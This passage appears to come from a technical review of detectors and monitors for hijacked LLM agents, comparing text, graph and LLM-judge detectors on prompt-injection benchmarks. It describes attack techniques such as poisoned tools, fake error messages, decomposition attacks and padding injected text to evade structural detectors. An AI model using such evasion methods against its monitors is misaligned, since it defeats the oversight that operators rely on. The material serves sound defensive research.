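| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

To express the value of such a pair, Yang calculates how many independent detectors would have the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1, so they work as well as two independent detectors. For the two judges it is only 1.3. When two detectors have the same miss rate and miss exactly the same attacks, n is 1.

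A detector that catches more attacks on its own doesn't always add more to a combination. A package of extra rules reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but added nothing to any combination of three judges because the judges already caught the attacks that the extra rules newly caught. On its own, a crude blocklist missed 85.7% of attacks, but it caught a few that three judges had missed. These counts leave out the harmless actions that each addition would block.

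This is fairly good evidence that two ways of processing the same text can have complementary errors. The rules and the judges all take the proposed action as input, so the rules add no new data. A session graph might do better still if it also records where information came from, but Yang didn't test one.

The near-zero correlation may not hold for new attacks. The developers tuned the rules on one of the three datasets and added rules after finding gaps with another. Those additions could have caught attacks that both the rules and the judges would otherwise have missed. The rules missed 52.9% of attacks in the third dataset, which covers areas they weren't written for. That dataset contains only 87 of the 560 attacks but about 46 of the rules' 75 misses.

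In another test, on data from outside the project, every detector missed most attacks. The overlap between the attacks missed by the rules and those missed by the judges was about halfway between what independent misses would produce and complete overlap. No attacker adapted to the detectors in any of these tests. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them and then concentrate on misleading the judge.

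### A graph detector and a text detector

No published study appears to have measured how strongly a graph detector's misses correlate with a text detector's. The misses could be independent, overlap as heavily as those of two judges, or tend to fall on different attacks. The seven-safeguard study can't be used to decide between these possibilities because it included no graph detector.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, compared detectors that use different data. One scans tool descriptions for fixed patterns. The others, trained classifiers and a language model judge, use records of the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system, in most cases along with the agent's transcript. On 731 attacks through tampered tools, the joint results imply φ values between −0.08 and 0.03.

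A low correlation between two detectors' misses is valuable only if both can tell attacks from harmless sessions, and the scanner barely could here. It flagged 15.9% of the attacks and 16.3% of the sessions without a successful attack. An alarm that went off at random would also have a φ near zero with any other detector. The best classifier missed 14 attacks on its own. Adding the scanner would reduce that to 13 but interrupt about one in six harmless sessions.

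King and colleagues also found that different attacks leave evidence in different records. For attacks that secretly copied data into a log, the average AUROC was 0.976 with the operating-system record and 0.586 with the application record, which contains the transcript and tool descriptions. For attacks that manipulated retrieved references, the average was 0.703 with the operating-system record and 0.906 with the application record. This suggests that detectors using the two records make complementary errors, but neither record is a session graph, and the AUROCs don't show which individual attacks both detectors would miss.

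The ablation by Song and colleagues has the same gap. Their text-only and structure-only detectors had nearly equal AUROCs on decomposition attacks. Suppose each missed 35 of the 174 attacks at a chosen threshold. The two might miss the same 35 attacks or entirely different ones, so an operator who flagged a session when either detector fired would miss between 0% and about 20% of attacks. The joint detector's higher AUROC doesn't show how much the misses overlap, because a jointly trained network can also find patterns that neither separate detector uses.

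Blunt injections and decomposition attacks should be hard for different detectors, but both kinds of detector could miss a swapped account number, as in the earlier invoice example. Graph detectors that use wording to label nodes or draw edges, such as those of Song and colleagues and of Zavrak, could also make some of the same errors as a text detector.

A good first test would be to set Song and colleagues' two separate detectors to the same false-positive rate, run them on the same sessions and count the attacks in each family that both miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed's control could be adapted by measuring the correlation between the misses of two text-only detectors that differ only in their random starting values. If the misses of a text detector and a graph detector were much less correlated than that at similar miss rates, the graph would be adding more than another training run of the text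 detector could.

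## Tests with several attack families

An evaluation can include several attack families in two ways. In a *mixed test set*, each session contains at most one attack, and the attacks come from different families. A *multi-attack session* contains more than one attack, such as a poisoned web page and a malicious tool. Only multi-attack sessions can show whether one attack makes another easier or harder to detect.

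Nearly all the detector tests described so far use mixed test sets or a single attack family. Song et al. and Hassan et al. both train on several datasets and test on one attack at a time. Zavrak comes a little closer to multi-attack sessions, because most of the attacked sessions have both tool inputs and outputs altered. Two benchmarks for agents put different attacks into one session, but they mainly measure whether the attacks succeed, not whether a detector flags them.

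### How the mix changes the ranking

Suppose a text detector catches 95% of the attacks in family A, such as blunt injections, and 40% of those in family B, such as decomposition attacks. Suppose a graph detector catches 50% of A and 90% of B. If a is the share of attacks in A, the text detector's overall true positive rate is 0.40 + 0.55a and the graph detector's is 0.90 − 0.40a.

Suppose also that the two detectors' misses are independent within each family. The sessions that both detectors miss are then 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5% of A and 0.60 × 0.10 = 6% of B. Flagging a session when either detector fires therefore catches 97.5% of A and 94% of B.

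| Attacks in the test set | Text detector | Graph detector | Flag if either | φ of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 95% | 50% | 97.5% | 0 |
| 80% A, 20% B | 84% | 58% | 96.8% | −0.19 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 67.5% | 70% | 95.8% | −0.26 |
| 20% A, 80% B | 51% | 82% | 94.7% | −0.18 |
| All B | 40% | 90% | 94% | 0 |

The text detector ranks first if more than about 53% of the attacks belong to family A, and otherwise the graph detector does. Whoever assembles the test set therefore determines which detector looks better, perhaps unintentionally.

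The negative correlation between the detectors' misses, which makes them look complementary, also comes entirely from mixing the families. In the even mix, the detectors miss 32.5% and 30% of attacks, so they would both miss 9.75% if their misses were independent. They both miss only 4.25%, the average of the families' rates of 2.5% and 6%, which gives a φ of about −0.26. Within family A, however, the graph detector catches half of the attacks that the text detector misses and half of all attacks, so their misses are uncorrelated.

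An operator who faces both families still benefits from the pair, because neither detector alone covers both well. As in the earlier examples, suppose each detector has an FPR of 5%, with independent false alarms and normally distributed scores, so the pair's FPR is 9.75%. Retuned to that FPR, the text detector alone would catch 97.7% of A, and the graph detector alone would catch about 95% of B. So if only one family occurred, the operator could do as well as the pair by using the better detector alone. But the text detector would catch only 54% of B, and the graph detector only 64% of A.

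Detectors can share weaknesses even when a negative φ makes them look complementary. If φ were −0.10 on the even mix, 7.6% of attacks would evade both detectors, compared with the 4.25% expected if misses were independent within each family. The evaluator should therefore compare the measured φ with −0.26, the value expected under that independence, rather than with zero.

Adding a family can also change φ from negative to positive. Suppose a third family, C, consists of attacks that swap one plausible account number for another, and each detector catches 10% of them. With equal numbers of attacks from A, B and C, φ is about +0.16. Differences in request difficulty produced a positive correlation in the same way in Alotaibi and Ahmed's jailbreak experiments.

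### Recall by attack mode

Zavrak reports recall separately for attacks that alter a tool's inputs, its outputs or both. The results below come from one training run of the graph network with text embeddings, tested on tasks absent from the training data.

| What the attacker altered | Attacks in the test set | Recall | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 527 | 0.869 | about 69 |
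| Outputs only | 77 | 0.818 | about 14 |
| Inputs only | 57 | 0.368 | about 36 |

Overall recall is about 0.82 because four-fifths of the attacks alter both inputs and outputs. Weighting the three modes equally would lower it to about 0.69. Input-only attacks make up 9% of the test attacks but 30% of the misses. There are only 57 of them, so their true recall could plausibly be from about 0.25 to 0.50, but even the upper end is far below the recall for the other modes.

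Zavrak concludes that recall rises with the number of altered channels. The difference between 0.869 and 0.818 is too small to establish this, but it is plausible because a second alteration gives the detector another chance. If the detector caught the two alterations independently, with probabilities of 0.368 and 0.818, it would catch about 88% of the sessions with both, close to the observed 87%. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has a good reason to leave the outputs unaltered, so 0.368 may be a better estimate of recall against a careful attacker than the overall figure.

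Zavrak also pooled the attacks from RAS-Eval and ATBench. The graph network's AUROC was 0.971 on the pooled data, compared with 0.917 on RAS-Eval and 0.762 on ATBench. The higher score doesn't show that variety helped the detector, because the pooled set includes 832 harmless sessions from a third source, which the network may have learned to recognise. The pooled data was also split at random, while the RAS-Eval test kept tasks separate. The overall AUROC also hides differences between categories, of which jailbreaks and misinformation were the hardest.

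### GRAD's collection of experts

Operators rarely have examples of every attack family at the start. Song and colleagues therefore tested how GRAD, their joint encoder of text and structure, could learn three datasets in sequence: decomposition attacks, poisoned tools and risky multi-turn tool tasks.

The simplest method, *sequential fine-tuning*, keeps training one network on the newest dataset. *Replay* also trains one network, but mixes in stored examples from earlier datasets. Song and colleagues' own method builds a collection of experts. After training on each dataset with replay, they freeze a copy of the network so that later training can't change it, then train a small add-on module and a new final classifier for that dataset.

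A router describes each new session by the share of each type of operation and the numbers of nodes and edges in the session's graph. It then picks the expert whose training dataset has the closest average description. For example, if one dataset's sessions typically have 12 operations and another's have 4, a session with 5 operations of similar types would go to the expert trained on the shorter sessions.

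The table gives averages over five random seeds and two dataset orders. *Forgetting* is the average drop from a dataset's best accuracy at any stage to its final accuracy. The last column comes from a separate stream of tasks whose training data excludes the test families.

| Method | Accuracy, three datasets | Forgetting, three datasets | Accuracy, held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 56.4% | 0.125 | 45.6% |
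| Replay | 64.8% | 0.063 | 39.2% |
| Average of all experts | 71.6% | 0.015 | 42.0% |
| Router picks one expert | 77.9% | 0.008 | 51.1% |
| Expert for the true task | 79.9% | 0 | 49.4% |

On the three datasets, routing beats replay by 13.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 19.1) and comes within two points of a router that is always given the true dataset. Averaging all the experts' scores does worse, presumably because experts trained for other datasets dilute the relevant expert's score. Routing also takes less compute, since only one expert has to run.

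The router's task is easier here than it might be in practice. The datasets come from different benchmarks, and their sessions differ in length and in the operations they contain, regardless of the attack. In a real system, one agent might produce all the sessions, so there would be fewer such cues. Many test sessions also share a scenario, case or template with training sessions. All five multi-turn scenarios appear in both sets, as do the cases or templates used to build about 60–75% of the poisoned-tool test sessions and 25–35% of the decomposition ones.

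The experiment shows that averaging detectors can be a poor choice when each detector suits a different kind of session. It doesn't test routing between a text detector and a graph detector, because every expert uses both text and structure.

### When the families are new

On the held-out families, the router leads replay by a similar margin, 51.1% to 39.2%, when every session has equal weight, but large families dominate this average. When Song and colleagues gave every family equal weight instead, replay led by 53.5% to 47.5%. This 6.0-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 9.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

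Which of two detectors scores higher can depend on whether the average gives equal weight to each session or to each attack family. Suppose a test set has one family of 80 sessions and four families of 5 sessions each. Detector X correctly classifies 60% of the large family and 30% of each small one. Detector Y correctly classifies 40% of the large family and 60% of each small one. Over all sessions, X is right 54% of the time and Y 44%. With equal weight for each family, X scores 36% and Y 56%.

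Weighting by session suits an operator who expects the same proportions as in the test set. Equal weights are more useful to someone who doesn't know which family will appear next, although they let a family of five sessions count as much as one of 80. Here the choice hardly matters, since both methods are right only about half the time. Better routing wouldn't have solved the problem, because the experts lacked the relevant knowledge. Even picking the expert for the true task gave only 49.4%.

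On the original three datasets, equal weighting shrinks routing's overall lead from 13.1 to 9.1 points. For poisoned tools, a gain of 3.8 points becomes a loss of 6.7, with an interval from a loss of 17.0 to a gain of 1.4.

The definition of a family also varies. In the decomposition data, Song and colleagues group variants of the same base case, so most families in a test set contain a single session. In the multi-turn data, each family is a scenario with about 11 sessions. Neither definition groups attacks by mechanism. Equal weighting across cases mainly corrects for repeated examples. One could measure how well a detector performs on different kinds of attack by weighting mechanisms equally instead.

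### BAGEL: adding text classifiers over time

BAGEL, the routed ensemble by Hassan and colleagues, applies a similar idea to single prompts. Its router picks one classifier, and the ensemble averages that classifier's score with the scores of a few others chosen at random. Each classifier is a fine-tuned copy of Prompt Guard 2 with 86 million parameters. The router is a random forest that uses nine simple features of the prompt, such as its length and its shares of digits and capital letters.

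When a new attack dataset arrives, BAGEL's developer trains one more small classifier, retrains the router on examples from all the datasets and chooses a new threshold. The older classifiers stay as they are. With five of its nine classifiers running on each prompt, BAGEL missed 9.5% of malicious prompts and flagged 6.6% of harmless ones. Running all nine reduced these rates only to about 8% and 5%.

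Hassan and colleagues simulated a series of updates by starting with three datasets and adding the other six one at a time. After each update, they tested the system on all the datasets added so far.

| Classifiers | Examples in the newest dataset | Router accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13,700 | 97.6% | 0.972 |
| 4 | 1,175 | 95.7% | 0.963 |
| 5 | 1,042 | 95.3% | 0.939 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 93.5% | 0.922 |
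| 7 | 60,000 | 76.1% | 0.955 |
| 8 | 2,033 | 78.3% | 0.923 |
| 9 | 464,000 | 80.6% | 0.938 |

They conclude that performance stays robust because F1 never falls below 0.92. This describes the pooled results reasonably well, but the table also suggests that some updates harmed detection on older data. The eighth dataset supplied only about 0.5% of the test prompts when it was added, yet F1 fell by 3.2 points. Misclassifying every new prompt would probably explain less than a third of that drop. One likely cause is that the average gives a classifier trained on about 1,400 prompts the same weight as one trained on well over 100,000.

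A failure on a small dataset would also barely change the pooled score. Two of the nine datasets supply about 85% of the examples. One jailbreak dataset supplies about 208 of the 167,828 test prompts, so misclassifying every prompt in that dataset would lower overall accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Hassan and colleagues don't give separate results for each dataset, so an operator can't check whether BAGEL still detects the attacks it learned first.

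Averaging helped BAGEL, although it hurt GRAD. When Hassan and colleagues used only the classifier for the dataset a prompt came from, BAGEL raised fewer false alarms but missed far more attacks than when they averaged that classifier with randomly chosen others. BAGEL's datasets overlap more than GRAD's. Six of the nine contain jailbreaks, for example, so a classifier trained on one may detect attacks in another. The overlap also means that BAGEL's router picks a dataset rather than an attack family. All of BAGEL's classifiers take the same single prompt as input, so the results can't be used to measure what a graph would add. Hassan and colleagues leave attacks spread over several turns to future work.

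### Reporting results by family

*Per-family reporting* gives the TPR for each attack family and the number of attacks in that family. The threshold should be the same for every family, because an operator doesn't know which family a session belongs to when deciding whether to flag it. All the families then share one FPR, measured on the same harmless sessions.

In one batch of a test that Song and colleagues ran with live agents, GRAD screened an agent's actions during 20 attacks, five from each of four families. Four attacks succeeded, an overall rate of 20%. All four were shopping attacks, so the success rate was 80% for that family and zero for the others. The overall rate describes none of the families well, although the rates for each family are very rough because they come from only five runs each.

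*Worst-family reporting* gives a detector's lowest TPR across attack families. In the two-family example, it is 40% for the text detector, 50% for the graph detector and 94% for the pair. This is useful because attackers can choose a family that a detector handles badly. An average over a test set is representative only if they use the families in the test set's proportions.

The lowest TPR measured across several attack families tends to underestimate that family's true TPR. Suppose a detector truly catches 90% of attacks in each of 12 families, and the test set has 50 attacks per family. The lowest measured TPR would average about 83%, purely by chance. Evaluators should therefore report uncertainty for each family and retest the apparent worst one on new attacks.

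A family with many prompts can also provide less evidence than its size suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations, using 12 families of attacks. In one family, all the prompts contain the same request and differ mainly in the text added at the end. A detector might recognise that request and appear to have learned the attack. The paper adds a test with 850 different requests in the same attack format. It also runs these requests without the added text, which helps show whether a detector responds to the attack or to the harmful topic.

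Even with equal weights, the average depends on how the evaluator divides attacks into families. Three of the 12 families in *Beyond AUROC* use the same persuasion method with prompts from three different generators. If all 12 had equal weight, persuasion would account for a quarter of the average. Combining those three into one family would reduce its share to a tenth.

Per-family results usually cover attack families that the detector was trained on. *Leave-one-family-out* testing measures performance on a new family. The evaluator removes one family from the training and validation data, trains the detector on the rest, tests it on the removed family, and repeats this for each family. For a combined detector, the evaluator must also keep the removed family out of the data used to choose fusion weights and thresholds. If the combination includes a ready-made text detector, its developer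 may already have trained it on the removed family, in which case the test doesn't measure performance on a new family.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses this method to test AdvGuard, a graph-based detector of attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. AdvGuard caught 99.9% of the attacks in one held-out family and 100% in the other three, with no false alarms. Each test set had about 2,000 prompts, half of them attacks, so it missed about one attack.

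These results are much better than GRAD's on held-out families, but the tests differ in difficulty. All four of AdvGuard's families have the same goal, so the common features a detector learns from three of them may be most of what it needs to detect the fourth. The harmless prompts in training and testing also come from the same pool, and the attacks may differ from them in some simple way. Training a detector without any leakage attacks, on memory poisoning for example, and then testing it on leakage attacks would be far harder.

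Leave-one-dataset-out testing is related to leaving out one attack family, but not equivalent, because a dataset can contain several families and a family can appear in several datasets. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), Fomin trained activation probes on 18 datasets and got a lower AUROC on held-out datasets than on ordinary test splits. This kind of drop can come from new attacks, different formatting or different harmless examples.

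### Several attacks in one session

In the two-family example, suppose a session contains one attack from A and one from B, and detections are independent. The text detector misses both attacks with probability 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, so it flags 97% of such sessions. The graph detector flags 95%, and the pair flags 99.9%. By this measure, sessions with two attacks are easier to detect than sessions with one.

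Catching both attacks is much harder. The text detector catches both in 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of sessions, the graph detector in 45% and the pair in about 92%. Missing one matters if an operator removes a planted instruction and lets the agent continue, because the other attack may still succeed. Ending the session at the first alarm avoids this problem, but only if the alarm comes before either attack has done harm. An operator can't tell from a score for the whole session which attack triggered the alarm.

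The independence assumption may also fail because one attack can change the agent's response to another. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) provides some evidence on this by combining direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning in one run. Across 13 language models, the combined attack succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 72.7%, 27.6% and 7.9% for the three attacks alone. If the three attacks had succeeded independently on each model, the average would have been about 79%, so having more attempts could account for most of the increase. ASB tests its defences only against individual attacks, so it doesn't show how well a detector would handle the combination.

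In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven pairs of attacks through malicious tools on ten models. Three of the techniques steer the agent towards a malicious tool but do no damage themselves, so the benchmark has no separate success rates for them.

| First attack | Second attack | First alone | Second alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the tool's description | Message posing as the user | 20.2% | 45.7% | 56.1% |
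| Instruction in the tool's description | Fake error message | 20.2% | 39.2% | 52.9% |
| Name similar to a genuine tool's | Fake error message | – | 39.2% | 14.6% |
| Description that praises the tool | Fake error message | – | 39.2% | 30.4% |
| Description that praises the tool | Message posing as the user | – | 45.7% | 32.4% |
| Description that praises the tool | Request for unneeded data | – | 76.5% | 42.5% |
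| Referral to another tool | Request for unneeded data | – | 76.5% | 53.8% |

Only the top two pairs fit Zhang and colleagues' description of mixed attacks as reinforcing each other. In the other five, the combination succeeds less often than the damaging attack alone, probably because the steering must first work on the agent, which adds a step that can fail.

Even for the top two pairs, the average gain is about what two independent attempts would produce. The pairs succeeded 56.1% and 52.9% of the time, compared with an expected 60% and 52% or so. Individual models differed much more from the expected rates, which suggests that one attack can strengthen or weaken another depending on the model. When the tool's description contained an instruction and the tool then returned a fake error, Llama 3.3 70B failed 66% of the time, compared with an expected 27%, while Qwen3 8B failed 22% of the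 time, compared with an expected 67%.

Zhang and colleagues tested a detector, a fine-tuned language model that checks the agent's tool interactions for risky behaviour. It lowered the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but it also lowered the share of user tasks the agents completed from 56.5% to 48.9%. These averages combine five single attacks with seven pairs of attacks, so they don't show whether the detector did better or worse when a session contained two attacks instead of one.

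Attacks may also build on each other across sessions when an agent has a memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) studies this and notes that the earlier work it reviews treats a prompt injection as succeeding or failing within one task. A detector that resets after every session would have no record of earlier attacks.

Neither benchmark runs a text detector and a graph detector on the same multi-attack sessions. A test that did so could pair a blunt injection with a decomposition attack, in both orders, and compare the results with sessions that contain only one of the attacks. For each attack, the evaluator would record whether either detector raised an alarm before the harm occurred. The injection is also worth testing as a decoy, because an operator who finds and removes it might assume the session is safe while the decomposition attack continues through requests that look ordinary.

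## Tests with rare attacks, unfamiliar tools and new datasets

Attacks make up a large share of most test sets described so far, and the training and test sessions usually come from the same source. But in an operator's traffic, successful attacks are probably rare, and the agents use tools and handle tasks that no training set contained.

### Precision at low prevalence

Precision, the share of alarms that real attacks trigger, depends on prevalence. If π is the prevalence,

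precision = π × TPR / ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR )

Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions (2%) are attacks and the other 980 are harmless. A single detector has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01. Adding a second detector raises the TPR to 0.90 and the FPR to 0.02.

| | Single detector | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught per 1,000 sessions | 16 | 18 |
| False alerts per 1,000 sessions | 9.8 | 19.6 |
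| Precision at 2% prevalence | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Precision at 50% prevalence | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 0.07 | 0.04 |

At 2% prevalence, catching the two extra attacks adds about ten false alerts. That may be worthwhile if a missed attack empties a bank account and a false alert takes a minute to check. At 0.1% prevalence, each extra attack caught comes with about 100 false alerts. Both precisions are close to 1 on a balanced test set, so the problem would not be visible there.

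Lowering the first detector's threshold would also catch some of the extra attacks credited to the second detector. If the first detector's scores follow normal distributions of equal width, lowering its threshold until the FPR is 0.02 would raise its TPR to 0.87, and it would catch 17.3 attacks alone. At the same number of false alerts, the second detector therefore helps catch less than one more attack per 1,000 sessions.

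The FPR also depends on whether it is measured per tool output or per session. A detector that flags 1% of harmless tool outputs will flag about 18% of harmless sessions with 20 outputs each, if its false alarms are independent. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the text detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, and those outputs belonged to 69% of the tasks.

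### A good AUROC with mostly false alerts

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' tool-call records, including those of Agent-Sentry and Zavrak's detector. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each mixed test set, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as AUROC. Six didn't test on a second benchmark or source, and only one tested against attackers who adapt. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed some work.

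They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a dataset of synthetic agent sessions, with these detectors:

- The *behaviour* detector is a logistic regression on ten features, such as the number of calls and the average length of tool responses. It doesn't identify individual tools, but two of the features depend on how many calls use a tool with a word such as "send" or "delete" in its name.
- The *behaviour-and-tools* detector adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
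- The *sequence* detector is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten features.
- The *step-embedding* detector is a network that reads a numerical summary of each step's full text.
- The *word* detector is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the whole record, including any injected text.
- The *monitor*, Meta's AlignmentCheck, is a prompt for a language model. It presents the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It leaves out the tools' responses.

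The first three are structural detectors. For the trained detectors, Abbasi and colleagues chose the threshold that flagged 80% of attacks in the training data. The monitor flags a session if it flags any action in that session.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
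| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Words | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | at least 0.77 |
| Monitor with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Monitor with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

Despite an AUROC of 0.879, the behaviour-and-tools detector has a precision of 0.076, which means about 12 false alerts for every real one. In 1,000 sessions containing 20 attacks, it would catch 15 attacks and raise 188 false alerts. The low precision is partly due to the threshold, which is set to catch 80% of attacks. A stricter threshold would improve precision but miss more attacks.

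Precision depends on the kind of harmless session about as much as on prevalence. Of the 825 harmless test sessions, 225 were *hard negatives*, which look suspicious, such as one in which a colleague asks for a report to be sent to the company's own audit address. The behaviour-and-tools detector flagged 12% of the ordinary sessions and 39% of the hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives.

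### When the tools are new

The behaviour-and-tools detector is itself a combination. On AgentDrift's standard split, it has an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.830 for behaviour alone and 0.777 for tool counts alone. Abbasi and colleagues tested whether this gain persists when the agent uses new tools.

They define *tool coverage* as the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also appears in the training data. To lower coverage, they replaced a random selection of tool names with "unknown" at test time and left everything else unchanged, including the ten behaviour features.

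| Tool coverage | Behaviour | Behaviour and tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 0.775 | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 0.483 | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 0.225 | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0 | 0.830 | 0.787 |

The gain from combining the detectors disappeared at about half coverage, and below that the combination did worse than one of its component detectors. The sequence detector's score fell even further, from 0.936 to 0.674. It ranked first among the three structural detectors when every tool was familiar and last when none were.

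The cause is that when every tool is unknown, all the tool counts are zero, and no training session had that input. The regression still turns the zeros into a fixed contribution, which was 1.7 to 1.9 in log-odds when Abbasi and colleagues held out whole domains. A session that would otherwise score 0.20 then scores about 0.6. Adding the same amount to every session doesn't change the ranking, but it pushes harmless sessions over the threshold. In the masking test, the FPR rose from 19% to 66%.

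The ranking also gets worse because training fits the behaviour weights to work alongside the tool counts. Without useful counts, those weights rank sessions less well than the weights the behaviour detector learned when trained alone.

The sequence detector represents every unknown tool by the same vector, which training never adjusted because no training session contained an unknown tool. When a whole domain was new, this vector helped raise the average log-odds of harmless sessions to 6.5 above the training level.

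*Dropout* on the tool inputs trains the detector to handle missing tool names. Song and colleagues similarly blanked out parts of GRAD's input. For the regression, Abbasi and colleagues added a second copy of the training sessions with every tool count set to zero. For the sequence detector, they replaced each tool name in training with "unknown" 20% of the time. This raised the sequence detector's AUROC at zero coverage from 0.674 to 0.794, and its FPR stayed between 5% and 7% instead of climbing to 74%. Its performance at full coverage did not fall.

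Dropout reverses the loss in performance caused by unknown tools, but it doesn't make those tools informative. In a harder test that held out an entire domain and all its tools, the regression with dropout performed about as well as the behaviour detector. The sequence detector with dropout had a lower AUROC than the behaviour detector in all five domains.

A detector's threshold can fail in a new domain even when the detector has no untrained inputs. The step-embedding detector, for example, processes new tool names as text. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every held-out domain, but at the old threshold its true positive rate fell from 0.80 to 0.35 in banking, and its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% on web tasks.

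The behaviour features have a different weakness, because much of their signal comes from the length of tool responses, which an attacker can increase by planting text in them. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected responses cut the behaviour-and-tools detector's TPR from 0.77 to 0.03 and the sequence detector's to zero. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent. Even so, a structural score that measures something the attacker writes is no harder to manipulate than a text score.

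### Sessions that share a task

Zavrak found a related problem in how researchers divide their data. RAS-Eval has 4,402 sessions but only 80 tasks, so a random split puts sessions with the same task in both the training and test sets. A *task-disjoint split* keeps all sessions with a given task in the same set. The table gives AUROCs for the same type of graph network under both splits.

| Node information | Random split | Task-disjoint split |
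|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text embeddings | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The metadata include a hash of each call's arguments, which identifies a previously seen call almost exactly. If the harmless sessions for one task tend to use the same arguments, the network can memorise those hashes and flag others as suspicious. This works on a random split but is useless on a new task.

Metadata trail text by 0.09 on the random split but by 0.25 on new tasks, so a developer who set fusion weights on the random split would give metadata too much weight.

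A task-disjoint split doesn't always make the test harder. On AgentDrift, the tool-count detector scored 0.777 on the standard split and 0.788 on unseen tasks, because all tasks in a domain share one set of tools. Testing on new tasks would therefore not have revealed the detector's weakness with new tools.

### How AgentDrift was built

One language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all 12,536 sessions in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), and no agent carried out the tasks. For each session, the model produced the agent's thoughts, its tool calls, the tools' replies and a label for every step in a single response.

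The sessions cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. There are 4,000 ordinary harmless sessions, 1,500 hard negatives, 5,536 successful attacks and 1,500 failed attacks in which the agent notices the injection and refuses. The model that wrote the sessions was given separate instructions and a worked example for each category. For a full hijack, it had to write one to three harmless steps, then a poisoned tool response, then only steps that serve the attacker. A program rejected 3,364 of the 15,900 candidates, mostly because they used tools that were not on their domain's list. The labels were correct in 99.6% of the 1,200 sessions checked by hand.

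This method supplies step-by-step labels that would take a lot of work to add to real logs, but it also makes patterns in the model's writing correlate with the labels. About 29% of the injected texts mention an address at the fictitious domain ext-audit.com, and three-quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000. The injection nearly always arrives at the second or third step. In four of the five domains, most of the invented users appear in only one type of session, so a program that only looks up the user can classify 86% of all test sessions correctly.

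Pinjari and Saint-Germain report these patterns and recommend controls for them. Abbasi and colleagues found that using different invented users in the training and test data hardly changed their detectors' AUROCs, but other cues remained. The token "2026" occurs in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions and 5% of attacked ones, and removing all digits made no difference because many other words also indicate the category. The word detector's AUROC of 0.999 therefore mostly reflects how Llama wrote each category.

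### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Pinjari and Saint-Germain had not tested whether detectors trained on their data work on real agent logs. Abbasi and colleagues partly addressed this gap using recorded AgentDojo runs, in which five language models acted as agents in simulated applications. They used 2,294 runs in which the attack succeeded and 392 without an attack. Only 7.5% of the tool calls used a tool that appears in the AgentDrift training data.

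| Detector | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained on other AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. New tools probably don't fully explain this, since the behaviour detector doesn't identify individual tools. The two datasets also differ in their tasks, attack wording and definition of a successful attack, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

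The right-hand column shows that the detectors can learn AgentDojo, but it overstates their performance. Five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs. The same phrases occur in 94.7% of the failed attacks, so a detector that relies on them detects attempts but does not distinguish the attacks the agent obeyed from those it didn't.

The monitor wasn't trained on either dataset and had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It doesn't receive the injected text or its length, so it can't use those shortcuts. Comparing actions with the user's request may simply generalise better. But Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the result could be better than it would be on new data.

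Again, a monitor that ranked runs well didn't always produce useful alerts. With Llama, it flagged 90% of the successful attacks and 17.3% of the harmless runs, which gives a precision of 0.096 at 2% prevalence. With Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of the harmless runs, and precision rose to 0.32. But on AgentDrift, the Sonnet version flagged 31% of harmless sessions. Even with a monitor that needs no training, an operator would need to measure the false alarm rate on their own system.

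### Text detectors on new data

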